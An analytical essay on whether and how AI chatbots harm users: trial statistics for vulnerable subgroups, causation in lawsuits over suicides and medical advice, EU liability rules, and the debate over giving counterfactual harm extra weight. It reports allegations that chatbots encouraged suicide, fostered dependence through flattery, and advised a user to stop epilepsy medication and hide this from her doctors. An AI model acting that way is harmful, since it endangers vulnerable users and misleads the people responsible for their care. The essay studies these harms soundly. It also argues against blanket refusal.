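Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are socially isolated. It lowers the share who are content by 12 percentage points among isolated users and raises it by 3 points among everyone else. The share rises by 1.5 points overall, but the 12-point drop among isolated users means that the assistant harms at least 120 of them.

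However, the assistant might also make 15% of the other 9,000 users content and 12% discontented. Their average would still rise by 3 points, but 1,080 of them would be worse off, far more than the 120 isolated users the trial can prove were made worse off. An average loss can therefore show that a group needs protection, but members of a group with no average change or an average gain may still be harmed.

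### Small groups and many comparisons

In a trial that splits 1,000 people into two equal groups, the difference between the groups in the share who are content has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If 100 of the participants are isolated, the margin for them is about 20 points, so researchers would probably miss a 12-point drop in the share of them who are content. Reducing that margin to 6 points would take 1,000 isolated participants. Researchers could recruit them deliberately or run a trial ten times as large.

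Mental health trials are often much smaller than this. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only filled in assessments. If a tenth of such a sample were at high risk, each group would contain about six high-risk people. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which a statistical model predicted the largest improvements for people with the worst symptoms. The paper advises caution because few participants had severe symptoms. The pilot also had no comparison group, and people who start out at their worst tend to improve anyway.

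Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. If researchers check 10 traits against 4 outcomes at the usual 0.05 threshold, they should expect about two significant results even if the assistant affects everyone identically. Kirk and colleagues adjusted most of their main results for the number of tests. Ibrahim and colleagues also registered in advance which traits they would examine. These precautions reduce false positives, but stricter thresholds make real harm to a small group even harder to detect.

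If the remedy is a small change, such as a gentler answer for people who seem isolated, missing a real harm is probably worse than acting on a false alarm. A developer could then reasonably act on weak evidence and test the same group again in a larger trial. Weak evidence is a poorer reason to withhold advice from a whole group when it may help most of its members.

### Rare and severe outcomes

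If 1,000 people use an assistant in a trial and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant raises a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics. The analysis covered 9,347 patients, some seen by clinicians with an AI assistant and the rest by clinicians without one. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Fourteen patients in the assistant group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The paper reports an estimate that detecting modest differences in such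 rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. The clinicians were the users, so any harm the assistant caused patients would have reached them through the clinicians.

Trials are also safer than ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful messages, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their chatbot was escalating emotion in some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. These precautions were right, but they mean the results may understate the harm from an unfiltered product.

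*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so a trial limited to a single conversation may miss the harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews press reports of such cases, including at least three suicides or suicide attempts that relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed to. These reports can alert researchers to dangers that trials are too small to detect. They can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many the chatbot helped. Some of the cases have led to lawsuits, where the question is what caused one person's injury.

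*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, cites the American Psychological Association's judgement that adolescents, socially isolated people and people with an existing diagnosis face the greatest danger. This is plausible, but the trials described here barely test it, because Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only adults from the general population.

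### Recording who is vulnerable

To estimate an effect among vulnerable users, researchers must know which users are vulnerable, but people often prefer to keep the relevant facts private. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends that psychiatrists record patients' chatbot use in a searchable form, which would help researchers link it to later illness. Developers usually lack the diagnoses needed to make this link.

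Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers partly to protect privacy. No person read the conversations from the main study of ChatGPT users, and the researchers kept only category labels, which they linked to internal user identifiers. This limits what outsiders can check, and they acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes.

Misclassifying users can hide harm. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of flagged users are then vulnerable. If an output lowers the chance of being fine by 30 percentage points for vulnerable users and raises it by 5 points for others, the average effect among flagged users is close to zero, so a developer checking that average would miss the harm to vulnerable users.

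## Can it be shown that a chatbot caused one person's injury?

Nobody can observe how an injured user would have fared without the chatbot, so a claimant cannot prove causation with certainty. Civil courts require only that causation be more likely than not, and they accept evidence about the particular person as well as about users in general. The best-known cases against chatbot makers have so far produced settlements and procedural rulings, none of which decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's injury.

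### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that predatory chatbots marketed to minors had led to his death. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbots caused his death. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. The court filings contain no admission of liability, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to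 settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

OpenAI faces a larger group of suits in California, and Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 of them in one proceeding in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and flattery made users dependent on it, and that OpenAI failed to warn them. By June 2026 the proceeding included 18 suits by families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it, according to lawyers cited in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

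In one of the suits, the family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, alleges that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company said that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also listed misuse of ChatGPT among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam for using the chatbot as the company had programmed it to work.

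Such a reply is harder to make in an October 2026 suit over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

Other suits are about medical advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). No court has tested the claim that coming off the drug contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped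 Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). In another suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

Some suits concern harm that a user did to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit for her estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit for his estate alleges that it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause the federal suit in favour of the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The two suits need separate answers on causation, because without ChatGPT Soelberg might have killed himself but not his mother, or his mother but not himself.

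In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. This defence could succeed even if ChatGPT changed what he did.

Nine US states have also sued OpenAI, eight of them on 14 October 2026. Those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can usually win a deception case without proving what caused any one person's injury.

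### What a court has to decide

Together, the but-for test and the "more likely than not" standard require a probability of necessity (PN) above one half, given everything the court knows about the claimant.

The baseline is usually a product without the alleged defect, or a company that took reasonable care, rather than a world without chatbots. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide, wants a court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations about self-harm, so a natural baseline in her case is a version of ChatGPT that would have done so. A chatbot might leave a user better off than no chatbot would, and still cause an injury that a safer version would have avoided.

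California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges usually add a but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

An injury can have several but-for causes. If a user who died would have lived had either his depression or a chatbot's encouragement been absent, each has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1. Evidence that someone was at risk before he used ChatGPT therefore does not show that ChatGPT made no difference.

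The substantial-factor test and the probability of necessity (PN) can give different results when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. In Pearl's example of two marksmen, each shot has a PN of 0, but a court can hold that each was a substantial factor.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will apply strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

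### The doubling-of-risk rule

When the evidence is statistical, courts have often relied on a rule of thumb that a relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not. A US appeals court applied the rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. It required claimants who relied on statistics alone to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, but accepted that a smaller increase could be enough with other evidence.

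A relative risk (RR) above 2 can be enough to show that the chatbot probably caused the injury. The probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot's answer, is at least 1 − 1/RR, and this exceeds one half when the RR is above 2. But this reasoning applies only if the comparison behind the RR is fair and nothing sets the claimant apart from other injured users. For example, even an RR of 10 would not support a claim by someone who never read the answer he blames.

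A chatbot may have caused an injury even when the rule is not met, because the PN can be much higher than its lower bound. The average effect can be modest even when the effect on a few people is large. For example, a chatbot could raise the risk of an injury for 5% of its users, have no effect on the rest, and prevent no injuries.

| Users | Number | Injured without the chatbot | Injured with the chatbot | Share of injuries it caused |
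|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 5,000 | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 95 | 95 | 0% |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 120 | 17% |

The overall relative risk is 1.2, so a court that required a relative risk of 2 would reject all 120 claims. But a claimant who could show she was in the susceptible group would have a strong case.

Robins and Greenland objected more fundamentally that epidemiological data do not determine the probability that an exposure caused one person's disease. That probability also depends on whether the exposure hastens cases that would soon have occurred anyway, which 1 − 1/RR does not count. This matters a great deal in court because everyone eventually dies, and hastening a death counts as causing it.

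Courts can't yet apply the rule to suicide or psychosis among chatbot users because they don't have a reliable relative risk. Trials of chatbot use have been far too small to measure such rare outcomes, and comparisons between users and non-users are biased if distressed people are more likely to seek out chatbots.

### Coincidence and base rates

ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using it even if it has no effect on anyone. The plaintiffs' petition to the Superior Court of California gives a figure of 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If users die at the same rate, there would be

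67,700,000 × 14/100,000 ≈ 9,500

such deaths a year among them. If one in ten of these people had told ChatGPT about their distress, about 950 families a year could find alarming conversations on a relative's phone, without ChatGPT having caused any of the deaths.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but such conversations are common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the rate is the same among American users, that is roughly 100,000 people a week.

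If ChatGPT caused 100 deaths a year and prevented none, the total would rise from 9,500 to 9,600. That increase of about 1% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. If ChatGPT also prevented 100 other deaths, the total would not rise at all. In both cases, the families of the 100 people who died because of ChatGPT would be right that it caused the deaths.

At this base rate, there is only about a 1% chance that ChatGPT caused a death picked at random from the 9,600. But families and lawyers bring the cases where the conversations look worst, not a random sample.

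### What case evidence adds

Suppose that in half of the 100 deaths ChatGPT caused, and in 1% of the other 9,500, the chat log shows it discouraging the user from confiding in anyone. Then 50 of the deaths it caused and 95 of the others show this pattern, so finding it in a log raises the probability that ChatGPT caused the death from 1% to about 34%. If the pattern appears in only 0.1% of the others, the probability is about 84%.

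How strongly a chat log supports the claim that ChatGPT caused a death depends on how often similar logs occur among people who would have died anyway. A family usually has only one person's log. OpenAI has many more and could count how often a pattern occurs, although it may not know which users died. Nobody can measure how common the pattern is among deaths ChatGPT caused, because that would require knowing which deaths those were.

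Timing can rule out causation, since an answer that came after the injury could not have caused it. It is weaker evidence for causation. People often turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse, so heavier use just before a crisis could be a cause of the crisis or an early sign of it.

A person's history can make it more or less likely that a chatbot caused their injury. Suppose chatbot use adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk and protects nobody. The PN, the probability that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot, is then 50% for a user whose risk was already 1 in 10,000, but 10% for a user whose risk was 9 in 10,000. If use instead doubles everyone's risk, the PN is 50% for both. If it mainly affects people who are already unwell, a troubled history makes causation more likely. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is therefore relevant to the probability,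 but nobody can tell how much it matters without knowing which of these patterns is closest to the truth.

The same issue has come up in suits by teenagers against social media companies. The two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, as Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports. Such violence could explain a teenager's distress instead of the product, or it could explain why the product affected that teenager so badly.

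Users' statements of intention come closest to evidence of what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently. If a user writes that she will keep taking her tablets unless the assistant gives her a safe way to stop, she has said what she expects to do if it refuses. That is strong evidence, though she might have changed her mind or asked someone else. The assistant's earlier outputs may also have shaped her intention.

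Causation is easier to assess in medication cases because doctors know something about the medical part of the chain from output to injury. In a case like the one over the epilepsy drug, a court would have to consider whether the user would have stopped the drug without the assistant, and whether she would have survived if she had kept taking it. Research on epilepsy can inform the second judgement. But both links must hold, and if each has a 70% probability and they are independent, the chance of both is 49%. A court would therefore find causation if it assessed the links one at a time, but not if it assessed the whole chain.

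Engineers could replay a conversation with a safer version of the model to see what it would have returned, but the replay would not show how the user would have responded.

### Presumptions of causation in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes who bears this uncertainty. From 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and its makers are liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of fault (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Each country must pass its own law to implement the directive, and five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not put its bill to parliament. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health.

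Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 of the directive gives them two ways to have the link presumed:

- The claimant has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence, and shows that the link is likely.

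The company can rebut either presumption. Courts can also order it to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume the product is defective.

The second route matters most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact. In countries where the standard is "more likely than not", a claimant who can show that the link is likely may hardly need a presumption.

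It is unclear how far the directive covers a chatbot's advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. Claimants could reply that the defect is in how the software behaves, such as how it responds to a user in crisis.

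The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI, but formally withdrew them in October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The rules included a presumption that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output, but a claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury, which is the harder part in the chatbot cases. EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

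A presumption adds no information about what would have happened without the product, but it changes who loses when that is unknown. Suppose a court knows only a range for the PN, and rules against the party with the burden of proof if the range includes values above and below one half.

| Range for the PN | If the claimant must prove causation | If the company must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | company wins | company wins |
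| 33% to 100% | company wins | claimant wins |
| 67% to 100% | claimant wins | claimant wins |

The second row corresponds to a relative risk of 1.5 in a trial, and the third to a relative risk of 3. The presumption changes the result only in the second row, where the evidence is inconclusive.

This presumption can make a company pay for many injuries it did not cause. If a defect raises the risk of an injury from 2% to 2.1% and prevents none, it causes about one in 21 of the injuries among users, yet all 21 may be of the kind the defect typically causes. The company could not rebut the presumption with trial results alone, because any PN from about 5% to 100% would be consistent with them. It would also have to persuade the court that the defect protects nobody, or produce evidence about the particular claimant. The ordinary rule, by contrast, leaves people uncompensated when a product injured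 them but they cannot prove it. One argument for putting the burden on the company is that, unlike an injured user, it holds the logs and can run trials.

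## Should decisions depend on harms that cannot be observed?

A court judges one injury after it has happened, but a doctor or a developer has to decide before anyone knows who will be injured. Statisticians disagree about whether the fraction harmed should influence that decision. Some argue that it matters whether a treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Others argue that only the expected results of each option matter. Most of the debate is about medicine, and much of it is about a single hypothetical drug.

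### The drug that harms only men

In Mueller and Pearl's earlier example of bounds that meet, the drug raises survival in a trial from 21% to 49% among both men and women. Combined with survey data, the trial results imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man should weigh the risk first. They also think the figures could guide research. If someone found a marker for the 21% of men whom the drug kills, doctors could withhold the drug from them, and 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. The trial alone gives little reason to look for such a marker.

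Mueller and Pearl's simpler example, in which the death rate is 10% with or without a drug, shows the dispute more clearly. Suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it has no effect on anyone's survival, everyone should want it. If it saves 10% of patients and kills a different 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect it to scare away people who do not urgently need the pain relief.

But a patient who has no idea which group she belongs to has a 10% risk of dying whether or not she takes the drug, and the drug eases her pain. She has a reason to refuse it only if she thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

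### The case for averages

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor needs only the probabilities of recovery with and without treatment among patients with the same recorded traits, and should choose the option with the higher probability. If doses are scarce, they would give them first to the groups of patients with the largest average effect.

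The expected number of recoveries is the sum of the patients' probabilities of recovery, so choosing the option with the higher probability for each patient gives the highest expected total. Any rule that uses the same information but sometimes chooses differently gives a lower expected total.

Dawid and Senn apply this to the men in the example. Suppose a doctor treats a man only if his chance of benefit is more than three times his chance of harm. The chance of harm is 21%, and three times that is 63%, more than the 49% chance of benefit, so the doctor withholds the drug. Among 1,000 men, this spares 210 whom the drug would have killed, but 490 others die who would have lived with it. Survival is 21% instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how that could be ethical.

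The arithmetic is right, but the ethical conclusion depends on the assumption that every death counts equally, however it comes about. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save does not accept that assumption, although allowing 490 deaths to avoid 210 is a serious drawback of their view.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is any fact about how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the world determines everything that happens later. Even then, they argue, nobody would have enough information to use it.

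Their practical objection is that the calculation for the men requires the trial and the survey to describe the same population. Mueller and Pearl get their 21% by subtracting a survival rate in the trial from one in the survey, so any mismatch between the two populations changes it directly. As an example of how results can differ, they cite TARGET, an arthritis study made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols. Patients in both took lumiracoxib, but their results differed between the two. The average rule is less sensitive to such differences because it only needs a treatment that helps on average in the trial to help on average elsewhere.

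### What patients' own choices reveal

Sarvet and Stensrud reply that Mueller and Pearl's comparison was uneven because their counterfactual analysis used the survey, while the analysis of averages they criticised used only the trial. Sarvet and Stensrud give both analyses the same data by treating each man's preference as a recorded trait.

| Men | Share of all men | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | Effect on deaths |
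|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 0% | 70% | −70 points |
| Would avoid the drug | 30% | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| All men | 100% | 21% | 49% | −28 points |

The averages now show the harm and which men suffer it. The two analyses always agree on whether the combined data prove harm, so Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that detecting harm never requires counterfactual reasoning.

A doctor who asks each man what he wants and follows his answer achieves 70% survival, the same as with the hypothetical marker. Both sides of the dispute should welcome this. But following patients' wishes isn't always best. Among the women in the example, 40% survive if they choose for themselves and 49% survive if they all take the drug.

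The two approaches can still recommend different things when the doctor cannot ask. In their original paper, Sarvet and Stensrud point out that policies that give extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths when the outcome is death. Nobody could check afterwards whether such a policy had spared the right people, because nobody can observe who they were. Sarvet and Stensrud think patients are free to care about this kind of harm, but they are uneasy about a regulator imposing it on everyone. They say they are not promoting either approach.

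### Giving harm more weight than missed benefit

In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) work out how to make decisions if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. They begin with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it towards one.

Suppose a doctor assigns a gain of u to each patient whom the treatment saves, a loss of l to each patient whom it kills, and a cost of c to every treatment. If h is the fraction harmed, the fraction helped is the average effect plus h. The expected gain per patient is therefore

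u × (average effect + h) − l × h − c = u × average effect − (l − u) × h − c

If l equals u, the doctor needs only the average effect and the cost to decide. If l is larger than u, the decision also depends on h.

Setting u to 1, l to 1 + λ and c to 0 gives a harm-averse rule:

treat if h < average effect / λ

The number λ, called harm aversion, is the extra weight a harm receives. If λ is 0, the rule is Dawid and Senn's. If λ is 2, one person harmed counts as much as three people helped, as in their example of the cautious doctor. For the men, the threshold is then 28%/2, or 14%. The drug harms 21% of them, so the rule rejects it.

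A trial usually gives only a range for h. With λ = 2 and only the trial data, the drug's net gain could be anywhere from +0.28, if it kills nobody, to −0.14, if it kills 21% of patients. By Koch and Imai's additivity theorem, this problem arises for any loss that weights harm and benefit unequally. To deal with it, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a reference policy, so the choice of reference matters.

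| Reference policy | Worst case if the doctor treats | Worst case if the doctor withholds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | loses 0.14 | loses nothing | withhold |
| Treat everybody | loses nothing | loses 0.28 | treat |
| The best choice for someone who knew h | loses 0.14 | loses 0.28 | treat |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used their method to reassess right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The recommendations varied substantially depending on how much weight they gave to harm and which reference policy they used. Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing how to handle the uncertainty adds a subjective decision that people who use averages do not have to make.

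### Russian roulette and snakebites

The harm-averse rule can also give absurd advice when outcomes depend on luck. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine someone who must play with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, so the player should switch to the second.

If the two guns' results are independent, switching to the second gun saves the player in 6 cases out of 42, when only the first gun would have killed, and kills the player in 5, when only the second gun does. If killing counts twice as much as saving, the score for switching is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, so under this rule the player should keep the first gun, even though it is more dangerous.

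Gelman and Mikhaeil then apply the same numbers to a different case. An antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population. A new antidote fails in people with an unrelated condition, who make up a seventh. Switching would now kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil think reluctance to switch is more understandable here, even though the new antidote saves more lives.

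They propose to handle luck by assigning each person a probability of survival under each option and applying the extra weight only to differences between those probabilities. In the roulette case, everyone's probability of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching harms nobody. In the snakebite case, some people's probability falls from 1 to 0, so the extra weight still applies.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* criticises this proposal because the same payoffs can be written as different formulas. These formulas agree when outcomes are certain but disagree when they are probabilities, and one of them again recommends the more dangerous gun. The paper also argues that the roulette numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose 83% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if released and 86% would avoid it under cash bail. If the outcomes are independent,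 bail causes the rearrest of about 12% of arrested people, who would have avoided it if released. A judge might reasonably give extra weight to harm that the state inflicts.

These objections to the proposed remedy are fair, but the advice about the guns is still just as absurd. Anyone who gives harm extra weight still has to separate people whom an option makes worse off from people who are merely unlucky. Advice from an assistant probably involves both. A user's allergy is like the genetic condition, while whether a friend happens to talk her out of following the advice is more like the spin of the cylinder.

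Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that such preferences violate the standard axioms of rational choice, which rule out, among other things, circular preferences. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that the preferences can satisfy the axioms if they apply to complete descriptions of a situation, including what would have happened under the options not chosen. Two situations with the same results can then differ in value because one contained a better alternative.

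This also explains the circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments described earlier. The circle appears when each pair of treatments is compared separately. Scoring all three in a single calculation prevents the circle, but the preference between two treatments may then depend on the third. In one of Koch, Imai and Strzalecki's examples, improving the third option reverses the order of the other two.

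The proof shows that people can give harm extra weight without contradicting themselves, but it gives no reason to do so. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki say that choosing the weights is not a statistician's job.

### Deciding without knowing the fraction harmed

Watson and Beckers answer the objection that the fraction of people harmed is rarely known. The harm-averse rule requires only that this fraction be below the threshold, so an upper bound can be enough.

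In one of their own examples, Dawid and Senn combine the trial's 21% and 49% with different survey figures and find that the fraction harmed lies between 0% and 12%. They say that uncertainty remains in this case and that weighing benefit against harm could lead to the wrong decision. But with a λ of 2 the threshold is 14%, so the rule leads to treatment wherever in that range the true figure lies.

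Watson and Beckers then describe a harder case. The trial results are the same, but in the survey 70% of patients choose the drug, and 40% of those who choose it recover, compared with about 47% of those who avoid it.

| Evidence and assumptions | Fraction harmed | Decision if λ is 2 | Highest λ that supports treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% to 21% | undecided | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 0% to 16% | undecided | 1.75 |
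| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | 0% to 11.5% | treat | 2.44 |
| Trial, survey and monotonicity | 0% | treat | no limit |

Stochastic monotonicity, the assumption that treatment never lowers anyone's probability of recovery, brings the upper bound below 14% and settles the decision.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the rule is useless in practice, but the assumption determines the decision. The assumption fits the data because 42% of patients in the survey recover, which is between the two trial results. The data also fit a drug that lowers some patients' chances of recovery, which is what a cautious doctor would worry about. Watson and Beckers explicitly leave aside the ethical objection to treating "no treatment" as the default.

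Watson and Beckers use a definition of harm that also counts bad luck, so the problem of the two guns returns, and the safer gun still "harms" the player in 5 cases out of 42. They acknowledge that a λ chosen with fixed types of people in mind is therefore too demanding.

The table never justifies withholding the drug. Without an added assumption that implies harm, the harm-averse rule can overturn a favourable average only when some group's average already shows a loss. A doctor who can recognise that group can withhold the drug from its members. The conflict arises when the doctor knows the group exists but cannot tell who belongs to it.

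### One output for everyone who sends the same message

Developers of AI assistants often cannot tell which users a response would harm. For example, many people ask whether they can stop taking a medicine, and their messages may not show who recently started it. Training the assistant to respond in a certain way sets a policy for all of them.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall. It adds that some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse them even if only a tiny share of senders would use the answer to harm others. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, lists preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals.

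Averages are usually enough for harm to others. For harm to users, "best overall" could mean either the best average result or a good result that leaves few people worse off.

A good argument supports using the average here too. In the example of outputs A and B, a user who knows no more about herself than the assistant does has a better chance with either output than with a refusal. If all the senders are in her position, each would choose either output over a refusal. A developer who refuses in order to protect them overrides what they would all want, unless they especially mind being harmed by advice.

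The harm-averse rule would also be very restrictive for assistants, because the average effect of a single answer is usually modest. With a gain of 10 points and a λ of 2, the output must harm fewer than 5% of users. The trial allows anything up to 40%, and stochastic monotonicity lowers this only to 22.5%. Watson and Beckers show that, under this assumption, a trial alone is enough to justify treatment if

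average effect > λ / (λ + 4)

With a λ of 2, an output would have to raise the share of users who are fine by more than 33 percentage points, which very few answers could do. A developer who refused whenever the rule was inconclusive would withhold a great deal of advice from people who would have benefited from it.

### Duties to each user

The argument for averages is weaker when users know things about themselves that the assistant does not, because an assistant, unlike a printed leaflet, can ask about them. In an earlier example with equal numbers of long-term and new patients, an output raised the share who were fine from 20% to 90% among long-term patients but lowered it from 80% to 30% among new patients.

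| Policy | Share of users who are fine |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 50% |
| Give everyone the output | 60% |
| Ask, then give the output only to long-term patients | 85% |

A developer who feels a duty to each user and a developer who wants the best average outcome would both ask the question. Sarvet and Stensrud's account of the standard of care also supports asking, because the test is how well doctors act on the relevant information. It seems reasonable to add that an adviser should seek that information when a short question would reveal it.

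Consent is another reason to care about more than the average. Patients accept risky operations after a doctor explains the risks, and users might accept risky advice the same way. An assistant could tell a user that in a trial, 60% of people who followed the advice were fine, compared with 50% of those who didn't. But it couldn't honestly tell her how likely the advice is to harm her, because the trial doesn't determine that. She can still combine these averages with what she knows about her own health. The men in Mueller and Pearl's example benefited from choosing for themselves in this way. Her consent does not cover other people she might harm by following the advice.

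A developer may also think that losses matter more when they fall on vulnerable people. In an earlier example with 10,000 users, an assistant reduced the number of content users by 120 among the socially isolated and raised it by 270 among everyone else. If an isolated user's contentment counts more than 2.25 times as much as another user's, the losses outweigh the gains. This calculation uses only the average effect in each group, so it does not require any knowledge of counterfactual harm. Researchers have to record which users in the trial are isolated, but the assistant does not need this information when it talks to users. The method cannot protect vulnerable groups that nobody has thought to record.

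If two outputs have equally good average results, and there is independent evidence that one of them harms fewer people, a developer's decision to choose that one seems easy to defend. Dawid and Senn would question whether such evidence could exist, but their ethical objection would not apply, because the choice would not reduce the number of recoveries.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

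Evidence can show whether an output makes a group worse off on average, even when the group is defined by what its members would choose for themselves. For recurring problems, repeated trials can help separate lasting differences between people from luck. If the same users keep doing worse with the advice, a lasting difference is the more likely explanation. Nobody can run repeated trials of a single decision with permanent effects, and whether there is any fact about how the person would otherwise have fared remains a philosophical question.

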